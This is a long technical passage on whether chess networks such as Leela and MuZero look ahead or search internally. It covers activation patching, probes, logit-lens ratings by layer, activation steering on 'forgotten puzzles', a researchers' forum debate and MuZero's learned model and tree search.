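| Opponent moves elsewhere, player captures there | 122 | 11233 | weak |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves, and roughly the same for the seventh. L12H12 also takes part in the longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the third and first moves. Cruz concludes that the network applies the same mechanism to a certain arrangement of squares wherever it occurs in the line. A few puzzle types, such as 12334, do not fit the rule.

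The direct link from the fifth move to the first also helps explain how a 15-layer network could cover several plies. L12H12 moves information between them in one layer, whereas going back one turn at a time would take two layers, one to reach the third move and another to reach the first.

Cruz claims that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead", which means up to the seventh ply, the player's fourth turn. The evidence for the seventh ply is weak. The probe was only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on a random one, and patching had a small effect. The roughly 2,200 seven-ply puzzles also passed a looser filter, with no condition on how obvious the opponent's reply was. The evidence for the fifth ply is much stronger, at least in some types of puzzle.

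Other heads seem to specialise too. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it does not. Puzzles of types 122 and 123 don't depend strongly on any single head. An ordinary search program would handle all these positions the same way, by making moves and evaluating the results. Leela instead appears to have a collection of mechanisms, some of which cover many positions.

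### Two lines at once

To test for search as well as look-ahead, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two first moves and strongly favoured one continuation after each. Each first move had to have a probability of at least 30 percent, and every later move in its line at least 70 percent. The lines could not end in mate, and their first and third moves had to land on four different squares. About 600 of four million Lichess puzzles met these conditions.

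Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. If the network loses information that supports the follow-up to move B, it tends to switch to move A. L12H12 also seemed to carry information separately within each line. The effects were fairly small, and Cruz gives detailed results for only four types of puzzle, with between 36 and 111 examples of each.

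This is good evidence that the network represents two continuations in the same pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities in a policy must add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45 percent, and patching lowers only B's score by one unit before the scores are converted to probabilities. A then rises to 63 percent, although its own score hasn't changed. One could call this a simple search, in which each line produces a score and the output picks the highest. It could also be two separate patterns, each raising the score of one move.

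Evidence from Leela's newer BT4 network leaves the same two possibilities open. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* splits the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and finds the 100 that most influence each of the two leading moves. The two sets share about 13 features, or 7 percent of all the features in them. The paper describes this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. But BT4 also scores each move from its own start and end squares, so different moves might well rely on different features even if the network never looked ahead.

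One position in the same paper is evidence against BT4 reliably comparing the outcomes of moves. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. Even a one-ply search that recognised checkmate would choose the queen move.

Neither study shows the network comparing the opponent's possible replies, which is the other half of minimax. The main experiments in both studies favour positions with one clear reply, and patching the reply's square has little direct effect. Cruz's probes can recover the opponent's moves from the activations, so the network represents them in some form. The evidence therefore supports look-ahead along one line and, more tentatively, along two, but not a search through both sides' options.

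### Could a learned pattern leave the same traces?

In the forum discussion of the work by Jenner and colleagues, the commenter p.b. argued that the experiments do not even establish that the network looks ahead. It might have learned multi-move patterns, which would let it recognise positions where a certain tactical sequence works without going through the moves.

The mate on the h-file is p.b.'s example. A network could first learn that the knight sacrifice is often good in such positions, and later learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would need information about h4 to check for these exceptions, so damaging the activations there would also disrupt its choice of the knight move.

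This explains the patching result in the knight puzzle quite well. Something on h6 spoils both the pattern and the calculation, and the vector at h4 may only record whether a rook there would give mate. L12H12 could pass this information to g6, and a probe could find the rook's square because it is part of the pattern. In p.b.'s view, such methods cannot separate the two accounts even in principle. Any network that handles these positions correctly must have the relevant information, and the disagreement is about how it got it.

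Jenner replied that patterns and algorithms lie on a continuum, and he places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks it probably has no fully general look-ahead algorithm, but that some of its mechanisms for considering future moves seem to work in a wide range of positions. He bases this mainly on the attention heads and regards the probe as more debatable evidence.

Sharing mechanisms is not enough for a pattern-based network. It can have a general circuit that detects whether a bishop can reach h6. But if the training data never included a piece blocking this kind of mate, the network would have had no examples from which to learn how the bishop's access to h6 affects the knight sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would find the block anyway. This difference matters most in long forced lines, because almost every deep combination is new and no set of patterns could cover them all.

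The example puzzle may be too easy to settle the question. As p.b. points out, an experienced human in a fast game would play the sacrifice instantly, checking that the pattern's conditions hold but not calculating.

The experiments are strong evidence that Leela does not rely on a large set of unrelated patterns, each with its own circuits. If it did, we would not expect one attention head to matter across so many different puzzles, or the same arrangement of squares to have similar effects at the third and fifth moves. This is much weaker evidence against p.b.'s fuller version, in which specialised patterns share circuits. None of the experiments controlled what the network saw in training, so they cannot show what it would do with a new combination. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

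### Removing one motif from the training labels

In the discussion with Jenner and colleagues, p.b. proposed an experiment to test the difference. A network would learn to choose the best move and to predict whether the position leads to a forced checkmate. The researchers would remove one tactical motif from the training data for the mate task but keep it in the data for the move task.

Suppose the motif is the knight sacrifice that opens the h-file. The trained network would still play the knight to g6 and, a move later, the rook to h4, but it would never have seen a position with this motif labelled as a forced mate. If it looks ahead, it can still give the right answer by following its own predicted moves to the final position and recognising mate there. A network that relies on patterns would have learned no link between this motif and mate.

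p.b. predicted that the network would fail, with accuracy at or near zero on the missing motif. Jenner expected it to succeed if the motif was narrow. He was much less sure about a broad motif, such as all back-rank mates, where a rook or queen checkmates a king trapped behind its own pawns. He still thought success was plausible if the two tasks shared most of the network and had only simple separate outputs. The more separate computation the tasks required, the less he expected the knowledge to carry over.

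Success with a narrow motif would therefore not settle the dispute, because the network could predict mate without following the line. It could detect that the king has no escape squares, a feature it would have learned from many other mates. When Jenner described this sort of transfer, p.b. replied that it was all still pattern recognition. Failure would not settle the dispute either, because the network might look ahead when choosing a move without making the result available to the output that predicts mate.

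A broad motif would be more informative, especially with pairs of positions that differ in one distant piece. The mate would work in one position, but in the other a bishop could return at the end of the line to block it. A network that only recognised the general look of a mating attack would tend to give both the same answer, while one that followed the line should tell them apart.

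## How much of the network's play depends on looking ahead?

The experiments on Leela's activations used puzzles chosen because look-ahead seemed likely there. Leela may choose most of its other moves without it.

Doubts about whether such networks calculate predate those experiments. *Research agenda* (p.b., 2022) describes a transformer trained to predict human moves. It played one sensible move after another, then moved a rook from e8 to e2, where the opponent could take it. Making the network larger no longer improved its predictions, yet it still made mistakes that an opponent could punish at once. p.b. compared it to a strong player who somehow always loses. That network was trained on the moves of humans, who also blunder, whereas Leela was trained on the results of searches and might have learned more.

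### A test on composed problems

In 2024, p.b. tested Leela on composed problems, which are invented rather than taken from games. Composers try to make the first move hard to guess, so solvers normally have to calculate. The positions also look unlike those in real games, which should hurt a network that depends on familiar patterns. Unfamiliarity alone need not hurt much, though, since the network Mészáros and colleagues trained did almost as well as usual on puzzles with promoted pieces it had never seen.

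p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, removed those with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish. That left 54,424 problems in which White moves and wins. In many of them White is so far ahead that most moves win and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. Problemists count only White's moves, so a mate in four takes seven plies.

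Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It did better on long mates than on short ones. It estimated White's winning chances at only about 40 percent in the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30 percent in the mates it missed.

A program that searches would behave quite differently. It should have more trouble finding longer mates, because with 30 legal moves per position, a mate in two has about 27,000 lines of play and a mate in four about 22 billion. Once it has found a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning should jump to nearly 100 percent, because the result is certain. Leela's estimates showed no such jump, and even fell to about zero when White was far behind in material, although White was winning and Leela had picked the right move.

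If Leela output 100 percent whenever it found the mate and 30 percent otherwise, an average of 40 percent would mean that it found the mate in about one solved problem in seven. p.b. accepted that a mixture of this kind, consisting mostly of pattern recognition, would fit the results, but thought they ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill.

The trend with length is weaker evidence than the estimates. As p.b. points out, the composer of a short problem has few moves to be clever with, so the first move tends to be more surprising. A network that combined look-ahead with a preference for natural moves might also do worse on short problems.

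### Were the right moves lucky?

Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which may pick the right first move because it looks natural, without having found why it wins. His team had used the much weaker Little Demon 2 to filter out such cases. He predicted that Little Demon 2 would give many of p.b.'s first moves a fair probability. He also expected Leela to be less confident than on his team's puzzles and to often go wrong later in the line.

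p.b. had considered such a filter but expected it to provoke another objection. Critics could say that the test had picked out problems that transformers are bad at, only to show that a bigger transformer is bad at them too.

Jenner and p.b. disagreed less about Leela itself than this exchange suggests. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. p.b. was arguing mainly against search, meaning deliberately going through possible outcomes. p.b. argued that a network that learns a search algorithm should at some point need less stored knowledge, because the algorithm replaces it. Small networks sometimes go through such a change, called grokking, on toy tasks. p.b. doubted that Leela had done so. Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably hold knowledge and patterns, but he did not see why there should be one clear turning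 point.

p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to bring about checkmate. A general method for following moves should carry over, while patterns learned from real attacks should be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly thanks to something closer to pattern recognition, so this experiment would not separate their views either.

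Later measurements support part of Jenner's reply. Sandmann and colleagues recorded Leela's estimated chance of winning on puzzles that had passed a filter like Jenner's. It averaged 63.0 percent on 23,601 puzzles Leela solved and 21.6 percent on 8,648 it got wrong. That 41-point gap is about four times as large as p.b.'s, although the two groups of puzzles may also differ in other ways.

The same measurements suggest another reason for p.b.'s low figures. Leela's estimate for a position is close to an average of its estimates for the positions one ply later, weighted by its policy:

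V(position) ≈ Σ π(move) × V(position after the move).

Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 40 percent and estimates the chance of winning at 95 percent after that move and 5 percent after any other. The average, weighted by the move probabilities, is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 5 = 41 percent. An estimate near 40 percent before the move could therefore come from a network that gives a high estimate once the winning move is played but gives the move itself a probability of only 40 percent.

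This would answer the objection about luck in some cases, but it is evidence against search. A program that compared the two kinds of move would give an estimate of 95 percent, because it would use the best outcome instead of an average. On the puzzles that Leela got wrong, its estimate rose from 21.6 to 75.6 percent once the correct move had been played. Even a one-ply search using Leela's own evaluations would have given the starting position the higher estimate.

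### What each layer would play

Sandmann and colleagues read out a move after every layer to see how the network arrives at its choice. Their study was first published as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and last revised in November 2026. They used the same network as Jenner and colleagues, but in its original form, which takes the seven preceding positions as input as well as the current one.

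Ruoss and colleagues had also tested this network, under the short name T82. They called it convolutional, while noting that its exact architecture was unpublished, but it is a transformer. Its full name, T82-768x15x24h, gives its width, number of layers and number of attention heads per layer. Many other Leela networks are convolutional, which may explain the confusion.

The method is a version of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It takes the vectors after some layer, skips the remaining layers and feeds them straight into the output head. In a Pre-LN transformer, the vectors only have to go through the final normalisation first. Leela uses Post-LN, so its output head was trained on vectors that had been through every later normalisation.

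Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the later normalisations but set the results of the later attention and feed-forward sublayers to zero. Each skipped sublayer then reduces to

x′ = γ · (x − mean) / standard deviation,

where γ is a set of learned scale factors, one for each number in the vector. They also removed the constants that the later normalisations normally add. Keeping these constants changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Some researchers instead train a separate decoder for each layer, but such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between an early layer and the last one.

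The resulting players met in a tournament and played other programs on Lichess. Layer numbers start from zero, so layer 14 is the fifteenth and last.

| Move read out after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 906 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
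| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2099 |

The network's rating barely changes from layer 5 to layer 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the next three layers. The last layer alone adds almost 600 points, enough for an expected score of about 97 percent against the version without it. On puzzles, the late improvement is steepest for the hardest ones.

The logit lens measures how much of the answer the output layer can already decode, and much of the useful information may be in another form. Leela's rating of 1117 after twelve layers therefore doesn't show that those layers do little, or that a twelve-layer network would play at that level. DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network has only 8 layers and reached 2025 in a tournament that gave Leela's policy about the same rating as it has here. Leela is rated 1028 after its eighth layer, but it wasn't trained to produce an answer at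 that layer, as DeepMind's network was.

The patching experiments show that some of the network's play depends on looking ahead. Information on the third move's landing square matters greatly around layer 10, where the moves read out with the lens are still rated below 1100. That information becomes available to the output only in layer 12, when the attention head L12H12 moves it. The rating starts to rise steeply at the same layer, as one would expect if look-ahead contributed to it. But other things also change in these layers, and the ratings do not separate their effects from those of look-ahead.

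The late rise is also weak evidence about the plateau in DeepMind's depth experiment. The final layer has a special role because it is last, and in a deeper network that role might move to the new last layer.

### Solutions that disappear

Leela's move choices do not always improve from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black has to take on f1 with the queen, giving check and starting a forced mate. The logit lens gives this move 46 percent after layer 0 and 88 percent after layer 12, but only 31 percent after layer 13. In the output, the move gets 5.8 percent, and Leela gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8, which loses.

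Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for such cases, where the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They collected 8,648, the same puzzles on which Leela's winning estimate averaged 21.6 percent. In each puzzle, Leela gives every later move of the solution a probability above 50 percent once the position arises, so it can play the rest of the line. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

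An intermediate layer could have found the right move by accident. Leela's early layers tend to favour captures. In another puzzle, layer 3 gives 87 percent probability to a rook capture that is not the solution and almost none to the correct bishop sacrifice. Since 77.9 percent of the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a simple bias towards captures would rank many of them first. The queen capture on f1 already ranked first after one layer, which is probably too early for much look-ahead.

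To test this possibility, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. In 85.9 percent of the puzzles tested, patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares.

The researchers then took puzzles that showed this effect and in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. In these puzzles, they cut the connection between the third move's square and the first move's square in attention head L12H12.

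| Connection cut | Correct move loses first place after layer 13 (%) |
|---|---|
| Third move to first move, in L12H12 | 29.9 |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8 |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8 |
| Third move to first move, in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 |

L13H3, one of the heads that Cruz linked to look-ahead, partly takes over when the connection in L12H12 is missing. Information may also travel by other routes, so look-ahead could be necessary in more than 44.4 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, a preference for captures or checks may have been enough. p.b.'s general objection still applies, because a pattern that spans several moves could use the same connections.

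In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, so the last feed-forward sublayer must displace it. That sublayer can only reweigh information already on each square, so the change of move in these puzzles does not come from a new calculation of the opponent's replies.

### Steering against safe play

Because the replacement moves were quiet, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. They measured each layer's preferences using Stockfish 8's hand-made evaluation terms, such as king safety. They calculated how much each legal move changed a term, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability the layer's policy gave that move. A layer that gives 60 percent to a move adding 20 centipawns of king safety and 40 percent to a move subtracting 10 would score 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 ×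 10 = 8 centipawns.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This correlation doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting, so the researchers tried to change how cautious the network was. For each evaluation term, they computed the direction in which shifting a layer's activations would make the final policy favour that term more. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at all 64 squares, a method called activation steering.

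The most effective change, made at layer 13, reduced the weight on stopping the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles Leela solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 percent in a general set of 10,000. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Changes in random directions helped far less.

On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering solved 519 that Leela had failed and failed 129 that Leela had solved. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that Leela forgot about 450 puzzles, or roughly two fifths of all those it failed.

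Steering solved a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so in those cases it did more than restore a suppressed answer. This result calls for some caution. Puzzles reward sacrifices and direct attacks far more often than ordinary positions do, so almost any push towards aggression might raise the score. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

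Sandmann and colleagues checked how far this explains their result. Evaluation terms that better identified such moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45, but three of the four safety terms steered even better than this predicts. They also found that steering works almost as well at layer 2, although about three quarters of the gain on the recovered forgotten puzzles still appears only in the final layer. This fits their view that steering mainly weakens a late preference and does not help the network find better solutions earlier.

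Leela's training targets may have favoured the safe move, since its policy learns to match search results rather than puzzle solutions. To test this, the researchers ran the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle and took the result as the target that training would have set. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. In about three quarters of the puzzles, the policy read out after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was.

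The last layer therefore makes Leela's play in these positions worse by the standard of its own training, though it improves play overall by hundreds of Elo points. This is likely because training rewards whatever works on average. Positions like these were probably absent from the training games, and in most ordinary positions a move that gives up the queen is bad.

The logit lens also shows forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and widths from 256 to 768. The steering and patching results come only from T82, and nobody has yet worked out how its parameters implement the preference for safety.

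### Look-ahead in ordinary games

Look-ahead thus influences Leela's output, but learned preferences can outweigh it. None of these experiments measures how much look-ahead adds to playing strength in whole games. Jenner and colleagues describe its role across ordinary positions as an open problem, and Jenner's impression was that traces of it are much rarer in random positions than in puzzles.

Look-ahead can matter even if it rarely changes a move, because a single blunder can lose a game. If it changed only one move in 50, the chance that it would change at least one of Leela's moves in a 40-move game would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. If those changes prevented the loss of a piece, look-ahead could add a lot of Elo while leaving 98 percent of moves unchanged.

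Disabling attention heads L12H12 and L13H3 and letting the network play whole games would be an imperfect test of how much look-ahead contributes to the network's play. It would also remove whatever else those heads do, while other routes for look-ahead would remain. In puzzles, researchers can cut a single connection because they know which squares the solution uses, but in a whole game they would have to disable both heads entirely.

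A test proposed by p.b. would use an engine to detect when a move loses a piece and count how far ahead a player would have had to look to avoid it. If disabling the heads mainly added mistakes that can only be avoided by looking three or five plies ahead, and left the rest of Leela's play intact, the lost Elo would be a reasonable estimate of what these two heads contribute through look-ahead.

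## How does MuZero's learned search differ from a single forward pass?

Disabling two attention heads would give only a rough idea of how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play. When the search is a separate program, researchers can switch it off. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is an especially useful comparison because it learns the model of the game that its search uses. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learned chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games without a program that supplied the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, although AlphaZero had such a program.

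### Three learned functions

MuZero plans with three neural networks that learn together. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, an array of numbers that stands for the current position:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).

The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the hidden state after that move along with any immediate reward:

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).

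The prediction function f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state:

p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

Here k counts the plies into a hypothetical line of play. In chess, the observations are the last 100 board positions, and the hidden state has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The function g receives a move as eight extra 8 × 8 grids that mark where the piece starts, where it lands and what a pawn promotes to. The functions h and g have 16 residual blocks each, and f is far smaller. A residual block is a small group of convolutional layers that adds its result to its input, much as a transformer layer does.

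MuZero's network is trained to predict policies, values and rewards, not to reconstruct the position, so its hidden state doesn't have to represent the whole board. If an idle pawn made no difference to any of these predictions, the hidden state could leave it out.

### Training over five moves

Each training example is a position from a self-play game, together with the next five moves of that game. MuZero encodes the position with h, then applies g five times, once for each move. At all six positions, training compares the predictions of f with what happened in the game. For board games, the loss is

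Σ (k = 0 to 5) [(z^k − v^k)² − π^k · log p^k] + c‖θ‖²,

which is AlphaZero's loss, with the game's result z and the search's move proportions π as targets, summed over six successive positions. But MuZero receives only the first of them as a board. For the other five, it has to work out what matters about the position from the moves.

All five steps use the same parameters, and the gradient from a later position travels back through every earlier step. To keep the gradient's total size steady, Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the loss at each unrolled step by five and halve the gradient each time it passes back through the start of g. Suppose every position sends back a gradient of size 1, and g itself passes gradients back unchanged. Without the halving, the first application of g would receive a total of 5 and the last a total of 1. With the halving, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4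 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9.

The position five plies ahead therefore has only a sixteenth of its full influence on the first step. This does less harm than vanishing gradients would in an ordinary deep network, because every application of g also has its own target. A searchless transformer has a target only at the end of the pass, so its training doesn't specify what a middle layer should hold about the position two plies later.

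### One simulation by hand

To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over hidden states. Each simulation walks down the tree, at every position taking the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of earlier simulations through move a, P(a) is the move's policy probability, N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows by only about 0.04 over 800 simulations. The full algorithm also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, a step omitted here.

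Take the mating position in which White gives up a knight on g6, with some invented numbers. Nine simulations have run. Eight tried a quiet rook move, which has a policy probability of 60 percent and an average value of 0.50. One tried the knight sacrifice, which has a probability of 30 percent. Its value came out at only 0.20 because White is about to lose the knight. The tenth simulation compares

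- the rook move: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.60 × 3/9 = 0.75
- the knight move: 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.30 × 3/2 = 0.76

and takes the knight move. The tree already holds the hidden state after this move, so looking it up requires no computation by the network. Nothing beyond it has been explored, so the simulation follows Black's most probable reply, the pawn capture. This position is new. MuZero calls g once to compute its hidden state and f once to evaluate it. Suppose that f recognises the danger on the open h-file and gives White a value of 0.80.

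MuZero then carries this value back up the tree. The knight move's average rises to (0.20 + 0.80)/2 = 0.50, and its count rises to 2. In the eleventh simulation, the knight move scores 0.90 and the rook move 0.76, so the search returns to the knight sacrifice and can now try the rook check that gives mate. If the tenth simulation had returned 0.10, the knight move would have scored only 0.55, and the eleventh would have tried the rook move. After 800 simulations, MuZero picks its move the same way AlphaZero does.

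### What MuZero learns and what its programmers wrote

Even the checkmate at the end of this line comes from the learned functions. MuZero uses the rules only at the top of the tree, to exclude illegal first moves. Below that, it relies on the learned policy to give illegal moves a very low probability, and a simulation can continue past the end of the game. Training therefore treats a finished game as staying in its final state, so that the value should stay the same. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, and found that the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

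| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | rules | learned |
| Legal moves | rules | rules for the first move, learned policy after that |
| End of the game | rules | learned |
| Policy and value | learned | learned |
| Which line to extend next | programmed | programmed |
| How to combine the values | programmed | programmed |

The last two rows make the procedure a search, and DeepMind's programmers wrote both. MuZero can therefore show how much search adds to a network's play, but it isn't evidence that a network would develop search on its own. Through g, MuZero learns to follow a single line of play. This is closer to the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues looked for in Leela, but the comparison between lines happens outside the network.

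### Counting the serial steps

A single pass through DeepMind's largest searchless transformer runs 16 layers in sequence. A MuZero search in chess starts with the 16 residual blocks of the representation network h, and each of the 800 simulations can add the 16 blocks of the dynamics network g. If the simulations run one after another, the search runs up to 16 + 800 × 16 = 12,816 blocks in sequence, about 800 times as many. This ratio is only a rough guide because a residual block and a transformer layer require different amounts of computation.

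This count combines two kinds of dependence. One is along a line of play, where MuZero computes each hidden state from the one before it. In Guei and colleagues' experiments, trees with 400 simulations had an average depth of about 15 moves in Gomoku and in Go on a 9 × 9 board. With a network the size of DeepMind's, a hidden state 15 moves deep would have passed through 16 × 16 = 256 blocks in sequence. AlphaZero instead evaluates every position from the board, without using its earlier evaluations. In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero with 16 blocks per evaluation instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero stores computation in the hidden states and uses each further application of g to analyse the position more deeply.

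Each simulation also depends on the results of earlier ones. In the example, the result of the tenth determined where the eleventh went. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the effect of weakening this dependence in a small AlphaZero-style program, which can run 16 simulations at once, each choosing its path without the results of the other 15. With 100 simulations per move, running them this way lowered the program's estimated rating by about 235 points. With 1,000 simulations, the loss was 45 points, which is within the margin of error, and the matches finished about eleven times as fast.

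The number of network evaluations stayed the same in both cases. But 100 simulations in groups of 16 allow only about seven rounds in which the search can respond to what it has found, while 1,000 allow about 63. So it matters how much of the computation is sequential, as well as how much there is in total, at least when the budget is small. Part of the loss may instead come from how the parallel version steers simultaneous simulations away from each other, sometimes onto worse moves.

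Weight sharing lets MuZero run these long computations without adding parameters. The function g has the same parameters at the fifteenth move as at the first, although MuZero trained on only five moves at a time. A transformer would have to learn the same step again in new layers. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played about as well as AlphaZero, whose search uses the exact rules.

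### How much search adds to a network

Ruoss and colleagues rated two networks on the same scale in a tournament, each with and without search, though they did not test MuZero. Both searches use the exact rules of chess.

| | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved (%) | 88.6 | 95.9 | 99.6 |
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
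| AlphaZero, puzzles solved (%) | 56.1 | 82.0 | 95.6 |

Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. With those gains, the versions with search would be expected to score about 96 and 98 percent, respectively, against their own policies without search.

The value-only players already do a one-ply search, which accounts for 126 of Leela's 566 points and 215 of AlphaZero's 693. This search takes about 30 passes per move, which are independent and can all run at once. The tree search adds another 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero, using about 13 times as many passes, which have to run mostly in order. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of that gain comes from the extra computation and how much from running it in order.

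Another comparison keeps the amount of computation more nearly equal. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and runs 400 times in sequence, once per simulation, for a total of about 11 billion parameter uses. DeepMind's transformer is about ten times as large, with 270 million parameters, and runs about 30 times per move, for a total of about 8 billion. AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher than the transformer, but search may not explain the whole difference, because AlphaZero also had the game's history as input and learned from self-play instead of Stockfish's labels.

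Other experiments show how the gain changes with the number of simulations. Braun's network has 6.3 million parameters. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained on chess positions written as text. Like MuZero, it predicts the position after each move and the legal moves there, so the search doesn't need a separate program that encodes the rules. The two rating scales differ, so only the changes within a column are meaningful.

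| Simulations per move | 6.3-million-parameter network | 2.7-billion-parameter transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | 2923 |
| 100 | 2456 | 2988 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | – | 3209 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | – |
| 100,000 | 3251 | – |

The first 100 simulations add almost 800 points to the small network's rating and 65 to the large one's. One reason is that the large model starts from a much higher level. It also writes out an action-value for every legal move before choosing, so even without search it plays more like a value player than a policy player. The small network's gains also shrink as the search grows. The step to 1,000 simulations adds 469 points and the step to 100,000 adds 137, although the largest searches ran partly in parallel.

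### Where learned models go wrong

Unlike a rules program, a learned model is less reliable for absurd moves than for good ones. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the rewards MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. MuZero was trained on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. For the actions MuZero normally takes, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length. Among sequences of the same length, the error was larger for those MuZero was less likely to choose.

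He and colleagues then ran the search without guidance from the policy. To isolate the dynamics model, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Unguided search still worked to some extent for the pole, but failed completely for the spacecraft and in Breakout. The policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

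*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) offers a theoretical reason for this. Under a mild assumption, reducing MuZero's loss also makes the model better at predicting values for the policy that played the training games, but the result does not extend to other policies. In chess, MuZero could miss a surprising sacrifice for two reasons. The search runs few simulations of a move if the policy gives it a low probability, and if self-play rarely included such moves, the model may also misjudge what follows. Leela's search avoids the second problem because it uses the exact rules, though its value network can still misjudge the resulting position.

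Board games seem easier to model than video games. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with an added decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed clear for a few moves but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon became blurred. Longer searches kept improving play in both board games, but several thousand simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The researchers think averaging over a tree cancels many of the errors, as in AlphaZero. This works as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

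In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested at which stage MuZero benefits from search by removing it from different parts of the process in eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go but not chess. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

| Where MuZero uses tree search | Median score |
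|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose moves after training | 100 |

By the end of training, the network alone thus provided most of the benefit of search. In Go, even training with search trees only two moves deep produced a reasonably good policy. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program swings up a two-part pendulum. The ratings for Leela and AlphaZero suggest that it also makes a large difference in chess.

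Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which expands every move in turn, whatever its policy probability. Performance collapsed, even when an exact simulator replaced the learned model. They concluded that the value function was unreliable for moves the policy rarely chose. Chess networks do better with this kind of search. Leela's value player also evaluates every legal move, and it is still stronger than the policy.

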